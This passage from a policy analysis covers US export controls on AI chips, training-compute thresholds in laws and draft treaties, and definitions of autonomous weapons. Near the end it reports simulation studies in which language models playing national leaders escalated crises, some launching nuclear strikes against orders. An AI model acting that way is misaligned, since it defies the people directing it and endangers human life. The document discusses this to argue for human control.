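The new line also changed the purpose of the threshold. In 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had rejected the old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead and said the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible". The aim was a growing gap, so BIS had no reason to raise the 4,800 threshold as chips improved. The January 2026 rule returned to something like the older policy. Between October 2022 and January 2026, the level above which BIS would presumptively refuse a licence rose from 4,800 to 21,000, an average of 1.57× a year. Chip performance has been growing at about 1.62× a year. The match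 is probably a coincidence, since BIS fitted both numbers to particular products, but raising the limit in step with chip performance would have produced nearly the same figure.

### November 2026: counting a data centre

These rules all applied to the sale or delivery of chips, so a Chinese company could still rent time on restricted chips in another country and use them over the internet. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power this way was not an export and confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

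The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, largely closed this route. Sellers need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, the total covers all sites that share work as one system, so spreading the chips over several linked buildings doesn't avoid the limit.

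An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 12,000,000 TPP equals about 758 H200s. It also equals 333 B200s or about 200 of the later B300s. Fewer than 90 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which arrived in 2026, would be enough, based on Nvidia's stated training speed. The limit therefore covers a smaller installation with each new generation, even though the amount of computing stays the same.

Some of that growth in TPP is also less useful than it looks. The B300's TPP of about 60,000 comes from very fast 4-bit calculations, but at 8 bits the chip is about as fast as the B200. A developer who trains with 8-bit numbers would gain little from the B300 but would use up the allowance almost twice as quickly. The A100's number formats scored equally on TPP, but chip designers have since sped up some formats more than others.

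The limit of 12,000,000 TPP still allows a serious amount of computing. At 16 bits, it equals 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. A year at full speed would give 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a realistic 40 per cent of that would be about 10<sup>25</sup>, a fiftieth of the largest training run known by September 2026. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s came to 32 million TPP, nearly three times the new limit. The abandoned Diffusion Rule required an advance certificate to BIS for a shipment to an allied country only above 253 million TPP, according to a summary on JD Supra. The two figures served different purposes, but they show how much officials' ideas of a notable quantity can differ within two years.

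The November rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to other buyers, though American companies there are largely exempt. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users of shops and social media. This exemption depends on what the computers do, regardless of their power. Under a recent executive order, the rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".

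Nvidia had begun to act before the rule appeared. Downing (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that the company was imposing a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota on its cloud partners. Meanwhile, the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had jumped to $2.8 million. Buyers wouldn't pay that much if they could easily get the chips elsewhere, so the controls were still restricting supply four years after the first rule.

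### Why the rules changed

The table counts from a rule's publication in the Federal Register or, where no rule was published, from the announcement or letter. It leaves out the two sets of corrections.

| Date | Change | Months since the last | Main cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022 | 4,800 and 600 GB/s links | – | Policy | Tighter |
| Oct 2023 | Density added, link speed dropped | 12 | Designs under the line | Tighter |
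| Dec 2024 | High-bandwidth memory | 13 | New technology | Tighter |
| 15 Jan 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | 1 | Policy | Tighter, never enforced |
| 16 Jan 2025 | Checks by chip factories | 0 | Evasion | Tighter |
| Apr 2025 | Memory speed of 1,400 GB/s | 3 | Designs under the line | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Diffusion Rule dropped | 1 | Policy | Looser |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | 2 | Policy | Looser |
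| Jan 2026 | Case-by-case review under 21,000 TPP | 6 | Policy | Looser |
| Nov 2026 | 12,000,000 TPP per data centre | 10 | Renting abroad | Tighter |

Four of the nine changes after the first rule were mainly political. Only two responded directly to chips that Nvidia had designed to fit under a limit. The other three dealt with memory, orders placed through intermediaries and rented computing, which the rules had not covered.

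Some of these labels are debatable. The April 2025 limit was a response to the H20 chip, but the H20 mattered more by then because companies were spending much more of their computing on inference. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the November 2026 rule to rapid advances in cloud computing and adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. Politics probably influenced the timing too. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

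Faster chips did not by themselves force any of the nine revisions. In the 1990s, the government kept raising its computer export limits because ordinary machines overtook them. BIS could keep the 4,800 threshold because it wanted China to fall further behind, and the exemption for consumer products eased some of the pressure to raise it. The chip rules are therefore strong evidence that designers will build up to a limit and that buyers will look for capability the rule doesn't measure, but weaker evidence about how long a threshold can last under ordinary technical progress.

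The limits on finished chips for China changed three times, at intervals of 12, 17 and 9 months. That is close to what observers expected when the October 2023 rules came out. At the time, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* cited press reports that updates would follow at least once a year.

### Where a treaty would be worse off

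BIS can act quickly because a 2018 law lets it issue final rules without advance notice or public comment. The two rules of 2026 took effect on the day they were published. If the parties to a treaty had agreed to close the A800 gap in October 2023, when BIS did, and had taken the median 21 months to bring the change into force, the A800 and H800 would have stayed legal to export until July 2025.

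The law allowed BIS to act much faster than it did. The A800 was on sale for 11 months before BIS restricted it, and about 17 months passed between the first reports of the H20 and the April 2025 letter. BIS took longest to close the cloud gap. In October 2023 it wrote that Chinese companies were using restricted chips in foreign data centres and asked the industry for ideas on further regulation, but it didn't publish a rule until 37 months later. Even in the final stage, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that a draft was expected to reach companies as soon as September, and the rule came out in mid-November. Officials need time to notice a workaround, agree that it matters and overcome objections from industry. A treaty would probably face all of these delays as well as its own.

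Public negotiation also gives everyone advance notice of a treaty's limits. BIS defended the sudden start of its 2022 rule by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers. States that expected a treaty to limit military chips in three years could likewise spend those years buying them, unless the treaty also covered existing stocks.

BIS also benefits from companies publishing their chips' performance. Nvidia has to tell customers the speed of an H20, so anyone can work out its TPP. An army has no such reason to publish the specifications of a processor in a drone, so inspectors would need access to the hardware. The testing required since January 2026 suggests that inspectors could manage the measurement once they had a chip, but persuading a state to hand one over would be much harder.

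Of the differences between export controls and a treaty, the choice of threshold may be the hardest to resolve. The United States set its thresholds alone, to keep China behind. Two rivals negotiating a common limit would each look for a number that constrained the other side more. A limit on total processing performance (TPP) based on American chips would affect a country with many slower processors very differently from one with a few fast ones.

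### Where a treaty would be better off

China never accepted the American thresholds, so its companies had no reason to respect their purpose. They bought the permitted chips, rented the forbidden ones abroad and invested in Chinese replacements. BIS acknowledged in 2023 that its controls might help Chinese suppliers fill the gap. A state that joins a treaty has at least decided that it benefits from the limit, and it risks losing that benefit if a rival sees it cheating and responds in kind. This doesn't guarantee compliance, but it gives the state a reason to comply that China lacked.

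A treaty might also weaken the motive for building up to a limit. Nvidia's sales to China were about $17 billion in the year to January 2025, so it had a strong commercial reason to sell the best chip the law allowed, even though the American government wanted a different outcome. Under a treaty, governments would set the rule and control most of the military buyers, and they could tell their own suppliers to stay well below the limit. The cruisers of the 1920s are a reason for caution, because rivalry led navies to build up to that limit without any pressure from exporters.

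The benefit of slow revision is stability. Within ten months in 2025 and early 2026, the American government restricted the H20, released it again and then opened the way to a far more powerful chip. Companies and allied governments had little chance to plan around these decisions. No single party could loosen a treaty threshold so easily, although it could still withdraw altogether. But the need for consent that would have blocked the three political relaxations would also have delayed the response to the A800.

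## Training compute thresholds in law and in proposed treaties

The American chip rules measure a product that companies sell. Laws on AI models more often count the operations used to train the model, and several draft treaties would do the same. Of the five main legal thresholds of this kind, two no longer exist. The oldest remaining one, in the EU, has stayed at the same number since December 2023, while the compute used in the largest known training run has grown about tenfold.

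### Why regulators count training operations

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. For language models the usual formula is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A model's parameters are its weights, and tokens are the words and parts of words in its training text. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

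Training compute has also tracked capability. Researchers have found scaling laws, regular relationships in which a model's prediction errors fall as its training compute grows. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler note two practical advantages of measuring compute. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check how much a company used without seeing its secrets, and a high threshold spares small developers because training costs rise with compute. Capability tests are a better guide to danger, but they require a finished model.

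EU lawmakers in effect attached a parameter definition to a functional one when they added compute thresholds to the AI Act. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, they had built the Act around a technologically neutral definition of AI systems and added the thresholds after models such as ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations.

### Five thresholds and what became of them

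| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What crossing it triggers | Who can change it | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Reports to the government on training, security and tests | Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, agreed December 2023 | 10<sup>25</sup> | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports | European Commission | Unchanged in July 2026 |
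| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Export licence for the model's weights | BIS | Removed November 2026 |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Safety disclosures and incident reports | State legislature | Took effect January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Similar to California's | State legislature | Due to take effect January 2027 |

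A new administration dropped two of the thresholds because it disliked the policies behind them, not because they had gone out of date. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS's November 2026 rule formally deleted the Diffusion Rule's export category for model weights.

No publicly known model exceeded the executive order's main threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP while the order was in force. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first to do so was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the number of such models at two by April 2025. Epoch AI's central forecast was about 30 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment.

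Models reached the EU's lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP sooner. A list by Epoch AI, whose newest entries date from mid-2025, contains 33 models at or above it. Only four of them had appeared when EU negotiators agreed on the threshold: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

These counts are rough, and they lag behind releases because companies seldom publish their training compute. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models belonged in the count. When it estimated compute from test scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator can require a company to disclose the true figure, but under a treaty a rival government would have to verify it.

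### The Commission's unused power

The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law. Article 51 of the Act requires it to amend the number "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. It does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, a period they can extend by another three.

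In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on an update to the threshold, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex. France and Germany wanted a higher number to reduce the burden on their own companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) includes a review of the threshold. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, found that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens more models were about to exceed the threshold. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still shows 10<sup>25</sup> in the text for 27 July 2026, even though the EU had just amended other parts of the Act.

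A single institution with explicit authority to change the threshold and a quick procedure for doing so thus left it unchanged for two and a half years. This may be partly because the growing number of models is a reason to raise the threshold, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

### How capability separates from the number

A training compute threshold works as a measure of capability only if a given number of operations keeps producing roughly the same ability. Four developments disrupt that relationship, and DeepSeek's models illustrate three of them.

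Better algorithms are the most familiar reason that compute thresholds become outdated. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Twenty-one months later, DeepSeek-V3 outscored it on standard tests after being trained with about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a seventh as much. The EU threshold covers GPT-4 but not DeepSeek-V3, which used about a third of the compute needed to reach it.

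More inference compute can raise a model's performance without further training. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, a version of V3 trained to reason at length, answered 71.0 per cent of questions correctly on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. When the researchers had the model answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose to 86.7 per cent.

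Regulators could try to count inference compute too, but whether a model exceeded the threshold would then depend on how each customer ran it, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out. Extra inference compute has limited benefits, though, and the same paper expresses doubt that a model of GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times its normal amount.

Distillation can help small models a great deal. DeepSeek tried two ways of improving an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Training it by trial and error on problems brought it to 47.0 per cent on the same mathematics test. Distillation, which meant training it on examples produced with DeepSeek's larger R1 model, brought it to 72.6 per cent. By the usual formula, training the original model had taken about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. GPT-4o took about eleven times as much and scored 9.3 per cent, though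 it was not built for long reasoning and had much broader abilities.

Developers can also combine models into teams of agents that divide up a task. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a team in which Claude Opus 4 directed several copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone on an internal research test. Much of the gain came from more inference, since such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. No model in the team was trained further, so a rule based on training compute would not distinguish the team from its separate members.

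The four gains can add to one another. A developer can distil a model that already has better algorithms, let it reason for longer and then run many copies as a team.

### A first filter or a poor proxy

Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a crude measure of risk but defend it as a first filter. They argue that a company that crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator and test its model, and that the test results should then determine which safeguards it needs. They expected better algorithms to make any given threshold less useful, but gradually enough for regulators to adjust it.

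In a 2024 paper, Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes rapidly, and that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked the modest role of thresholds in existing laws.

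The DeepSeek results and a change in training methods both support Hooker's view of the link between compute and capability. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent, and at most about 14 per cent, to the compute used. In July 2025 xAI said it had used about as much compute on Grok 4's reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as on its pre-training, so counting pre-training alone would have missed about half of the total.

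Heim changed his advice. Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla (2025), in a study for the European Commission also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, write that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. They recommend counting all computation that directly changes the parameters of a model in use, and add that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

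They also suggest using the number to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than to track a fixed level of capability. A regulator might do this by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that such a rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. However, the regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, and the rule would stop covering models with a dangerous ability once the largest run used more than ten times their compute.

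The defence is more convincing about the consequences of mistakes. A company whose model crosses the EU threshold can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or poses no systemic risk, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so the rules could cover one like DeepSeek-V3. Because mistakes can be corrected in both directions, a poor proxy may be good enough for deciding whom to examine first, and Erben and colleagues still rate the alternatives as worse. Hooker's criticism is stronger when the threshold alone determines what is forbidden, as it does in most of the proposed treaties.

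### Draft treaties that cap training

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed banning AI systems developed with more than an agreed amount of computing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls its version a "Compute Pause Button", which states would enforce by restricting access to chips or building controls into the hardware.

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these starting limits:

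| What the draft measures | Limit | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| New training run | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Linked group of chips | Capacity of 16 Nvidia H100s | Must be in a monitored facility |

The main cap that Scher and colleagues propose is a tenth of the EU threshold. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall those weights, so they would limit how much further training the models receive.

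The 10<sup>22</sup> limit is linked to the limit on chips. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to do that much computing. A hobbyist would not exceed the limit by accident, and anyone trying to exceed the main cap with that many unmonitored chips would need almost two years.

Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, and after training the dangerous model might already exist. They also anticipate the problem that number formats cause for chip limits, so their draft counts either the operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

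The coalition's technical body could propose a new cap at any time, and the draft sets no schedule for changes and no limit on their number. If delay would pose a security risk, the body's director-general could impose a change immediately, but it would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and each would have a veto.

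*Keep the Future Human* (2023) also proposes that an international agency agree on initial compute limits with the member states, then lower them to compensate for better algorithms.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, examines a weaker agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Both could keep developing AI without being caught by surprise. The threshold for declaring a run resembles Heim and Koessler's filter, and an outdated threshold would do less harm here than in a ban. Daley still thinks verifying training compute makes sense only in the near term. He also expects politicians to fight over when better algorithms have made the threshold obsolete, and opponents to cite each possible evasion as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable.

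### Why a falling cap differs from a rising chip limit

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. A cap meant to stop that capability would have to fall as fast. Starting at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, it would reach 10<sup>22</sup>, the level at which monitoring begins, after

ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

If efficiency grew tenfold a year, which is closer to recent estimates, a hundredfold gain would take two years. One H100 running at full speed could then reach the lowered cap in four months. The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall, until the treaty covered computers that ordinary people own.

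Scher and colleagues address this problem by proposing to slow algorithmic progress. Their draft bans research that advances general AI and allows training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to use only methods on an approved list. The compute cap therefore depends on the research ban, and inspectors would find research much harder to monitor than a data center. Even with the ban, one discovery as important as the Transformer could make the compute thresholds obsolete.

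The old American limits on computer exports became stricter in practice whenever officials left them unchanged, so the industry had a reason to press for revision. An unrevised cap on training compute becomes looser, because developers can build more capable models under it every year, and those who benefit have no reason to object. A veto over revisions is therefore more dangerous in a treaty with such a cap.

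Each cut would also ban previously legal work and cover smaller developers, giving inspectors more places to watch. Scher and colleagues cite the battleships that navies scrapped under the Washington treaty as a precedent for a limit below existing levels. Unlike battleships, however, models can be copied, so those trained lawfully under the old cap would remain available after a cut. Their owners could still improve them with more inference or combine them into teams.

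### Small models in weapons

None of the legal thresholds was designed for weapons, and the AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Even if the same thresholds applied to armies, most of the software that guides drones would fall below them.

Suppose a developer trains a small program to find vehicles in pictures. Running it on one picture takes 10 billion operations, roughly what the smallest versions of YOLO, a popular family of object detectors, need. Training takes about three times as many operations per picture, and the developer goes through 100,000 pictures 500 times:

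10<sup>10</sup> × 3 × 100,000 × 500 = 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP.

That amount of training compute is almost seven million times below the EU threshold and nearly seven thousand times below the lowest limit in MIRI's draft. A single Nvidia A100 from 2020 could complete the training within a day. Ukraine's AI-guided drones show that models trained with little compute can still be militarily valuable.

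Training compute is a better indicator of other military uses. Intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations benefit from the broad abilities of large models, and an army that trained its own model would have to run thousands of chips for weeks. MIRI's draft covers training runs by governments as well as companies. But most armies will probably adapt a model that a civilian company trained, perhaps years earlier.

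A treaty could set a lower threshold for particular kinds of model. The 2023 executive order set one of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. For target recognition, though, the threshold would have to be around 10<sup>18</sup>, low enough to cover student projects, car cameras and medical scanners. The drafters would have to say what a model was for to separate those from a weapon's software. MIRI's draft was written to stop superintelligence, and its commentary lists image recognition among the "obviously-safe" systems that a better definition of AI should leave out.

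## Whether military AI can be defined by a parameter or by a function

A treaty could define military AI by a measurable feature of the weapon that carries the model, regardless of how developers trained the model. It could use features such as onboard computing power, the size of the model, the number of weapons one person controls, the time a weapon spends out of contact, how quickly it fires, or its level on a numbered scale of autonomy. A treaty could instead define military AI by its function, and the CCW experts, the Pentagon and China have each written a different functional definition.

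The table applies invented numerical limits to four existing weapons to show which of them such a definition would cover. The Israeli Harpy drone searches an area for radar signals that match a stored library and dives on a match without further human approval (Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The Phalanx, a ship's gun in service since 1980, can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. With a typical AI-guided Ukrainian drone, a pilot chooses the target and software steers the last part of the flight. An older cruise missile flies to coordinates that its crew set in advance.

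| Invented limit | Harpy | Phalanx | Ukrainian drone | Cruise missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 35 trillion operations a second on board | No | No | Usually not | No |
| Model with over 1 billion parameters | No | No | No | No |
| Over 10 weapons per operator | In a large salvo | No | No | In a large salvo |
| Over 10 minutes out of contact | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Under 10 seconds from detection to firing | Possibly | Yes | No | No |
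| Attacks without a person approving the target | Yes | In automatic mode | No | No |

Only the last row picks out the weapons that choose their own targets, and it doesn't measure anything.

### Computing power and model size

Recognising a vehicle takes little computing. A small object detector processing 30 pictures a second uses about 0.3 trillion operations a second. Apple rates the AI processor in its 2023 iPhone 15 Pro at 35 trillion, more than a hundred times as many. A limit on computing power low enough to cover a drone that recognises vehicles would therefore also cover the phone. The Harpy was already flying in the early 1990s, when no computer small enough to fit inside it came close to the phone's speed.

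A much higher limit might serve the narrower purpose of keeping weapons from choosing targets as military staff do. In modern armed forces, staff collect possible targets, check them against intelligence and the law, and approve some of them. Sari argues that a weapon could do all this alone only with onboard computing close to that of an intelligence centre, which is unrealistic at present. A limit below that level could in principle restrict weapons to the simpler task of matching what their sensors detect against a list. But chip performance grows about tenfold in five years, and better algorithms reduce the computing needed to do the staff's work. A weapon with a good radio link could also use computers elsewhere.

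The advantage of this number is that an inspector who opened the weapon could identify the chip. But a software update can change the chip's speed. In December 2024 Nvidia released an update that raised the rated speed of the Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and drones, from 40 to 67 trillion operations a second.

Model size is a worse choice. The smallest detectors in the YOLO family have about 3 million parameters, and the largest version of Llama 3.1 has more than 100,000 times as many. The Harpy's matching task doesn't require a trained model. As developers distil large models into smaller ones, more abilities will fit under any fixed size limit.

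Parameters are also hard to count consistently. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so drafters would have to choose which figure to use. An inspector with access to the model file could count its parameters and record a digital fingerprint to detect later changes. But each legitimate update would also change the fingerprint, so the inspector would have to repeat both steps.

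### Levels of autonomy

Fujimoto and Benz cite a proposal for states to agree on levels of functional autonomy in weapons. Engineers have used such scales for decades. On a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, a level 5 computer acts only if a person approves, while a level 6 computer acts unless the person objects within a set time.

These numbered levels describe functions, so faster chips don't make them out of date. But a weapon's level is almost impossible to verify by inspection, because the difference between levels 5 and 6 can be a single software setting, which an army could change after the inspectors left.

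One weapon can also be at several levels at once, for example by navigating alone but waiting for a pilot to choose the target. In 2012 the Defense Science Board recommended that the Pentagon, which it advises, stop using levels of autonomy because they were of little help in designing systems. A treaty could avoid some of the confusion by applying the scale only to the choice of target, but its definition would then be a functional one with a number attached.

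### Limits on time, area and people

Limits on how long a weapon may operate without human control are much older than AI. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. The CCW's protocol on landmines, as amended in 1996, requires at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allows no more than one in a thousand to still work after 120 days. Electronics have improved enormously since then, but the limits still describe the same danger to someone crossing a minefield.

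Autonomous weapons could have similar limits. In 2023 the CCW's group of experts (GGE) concluded that states should limit the types of target these weapons engage and the duration and scope of their operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

A time limit still loses some of its effect as weapons improve. A drone that flies at 100 km/h and scans a strip half a kilometre wide can search about 8 square kilometres in ten minutes. One that flies at 400 km/h and scans a strip twice as wide can search about 67. Limiting the area directly avoids this problem, although an army could launch more weapons and give each its own area.

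Payload limits lose effect when weapons become more accurate. If AI guidance raises a drone's hit rate from 15 to 75 per cent, roughly the reported gain in Ukraine, an army needs only a fifth as much explosive for the same number of hits. This greatly weakens a payload limit, but further improvements in guidance could add at most another third to the hits, because a hit rate can't exceed 100 per cent. Computing has no comparable ceiling in sight, so a limit on it can weaken by a factor of five repeatedly.

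Human limits change even more slowly. The time a person needs to understand a picture won't shrink as chips improve, so a treaty could require an operator to spend at least a minute on each target. But a ship may have less than a minute to react to a supersonic missile that comes over the horizon close to the water. The rule would forbid the Phalanx from working automatically, which few states want. Drafters would have to add an exception for defence against missiles, which would be defined by function. A ban on weapons that fire too quickly would have the same problem, and it could miss a drone that searches slowly before attacking people.

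A limit on the number of weapons per operator also relies on human attention, but that number is a poor measure of autonomy. In light shows, companies have flown more than 10,000 drones from one control system along routes people had planned. A single Harpy, which finds and attacks radars without an operator's help, would meet even the strictest limit. Inspectors could count drones and launchers, but a software update could change how many one person can control.

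Physical limits are easier to check than limits set in software. A drone's battery and warhead determine its longest flight and largest explosion, whatever software it runs. But a drone that can fly for an hour stays within a ten-minute search limit only if its software ends the search on time. Inspectors can verify how long the drone can fly, but they have to trust the army to keep to the search limit.

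The 2008 cluster munition convention combines physical numbers with a function. It exempts munitions that contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy or deactivate itself. Some exempted artillery shells release submunitions that use their own sensors to find vehicles. States have not had to revise these numbers since 2008, probably because the numbers limit how many explosives an attack scatters and leaves behind, and better sensors don't change that. The numbers would not restrict autonomy, but the convention was not meant to do so.

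### Three definitions and one drone

The CCW experts agreed on a functional description of lethal autonomous weapon systems in September 2026. A year earlier, Liu's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) had listed the definition among their main disagreements. Under paragraph 25 of the experts' report, such a system consists of at least one weapon and technological components "operating together". It must be capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the wording and calls it a mixed success.

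Delegates had argued over almost every part of the description. A draft from November 2024 covered weapons that could "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) required all three abilities, so a state could argue that a weapon fell outside the description because a person had done the identifying. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants at a consultation in January 2026 thought the draft had not dealt with this concern. Others had objected to the word "lethal" because they saw lethality as an effect and not a characteristic of a weapon, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* (Reaching Critical Will). The document list of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) shows that the chair was still circulating new suggestions for the paragraph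 four days before the experts adopted it.

The words "operating together" were a late change. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". EJIL: Talk! illustrates the difference with a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not part of the weapon under the old wording, but might be under the new one. The chair said the two wordings meant the same thing. The difference could matter more as armies link sensors, computers and weapons into networks, because the parts that work together may change from one attack to the next.

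The US directive uses a shorter test, whether a weapon selects and engages targets. This test doesn't require loss of life, so it also covers weapons that attack only equipment. The directive separately classifies weapons as semi-autonomous if they are intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

China's definition is much narrower. In a 2018 working paper for the CCW experts, China listed five basic characteristics: the weapon must be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China proposed separating unacceptable autonomous weapons, which have similar characteristics, from acceptable ones.

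The table applies the three definitions to two missions for the same Harpy.

| Definition | Search an area for any hostile radar | Attack the radars of one known unit |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | Autonomous | Arguably semi-autonomous |
| CCW experts, 2026 | Probably covered | Arguably excluded |
| China, 2018 | Not covered | Not covered |

The CCW column depends on how one reads an exception. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the experts adopted the text that a "specific group of targets" meant one the personnel had determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the weapon finds the members, the description covers the weapon. But the chair also said that a system's capability is what matters. A Harpy on the second mission is still capable of the first, so the two statements seem to conflict.

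The answer is clearer under China's definition. The Harpy attacks only signals that match its library and doesn't learn, so it lacks at least two of the five characteristics. China bought Harpys in the 1990s. A ban based on the 2018 list would probably cover no weapon now in service, since armies have little use for a weapon that they can't stop and that attacks regardless of the target. Functional definitions therefore give governments as much room to protect their own weapons as numerical definitions do.

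### Human control over nuclear weapons

The United States and China have agreed on one limit on military AI that is defined by function. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, six months after their governments' first official talks on AI. The statement doesn't define AI or set a technical threshold, so it applies equally to a simple automatic trigger and to the most advanced model.

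Experiments with language models give good reasons to want such a line. Fujimoto and Benz describe one in which five models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A later study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour, including nuclear strikes launched against orders.

The line is less clear before the moment of decision. The Pentagon plans to connect nuclear command to a wider network in which AI sorts and analyses incoming information. A president with only minutes to act on an AI-produced warning would still formally make the decision. A 2022 American policy review went further than the Lima statement by promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

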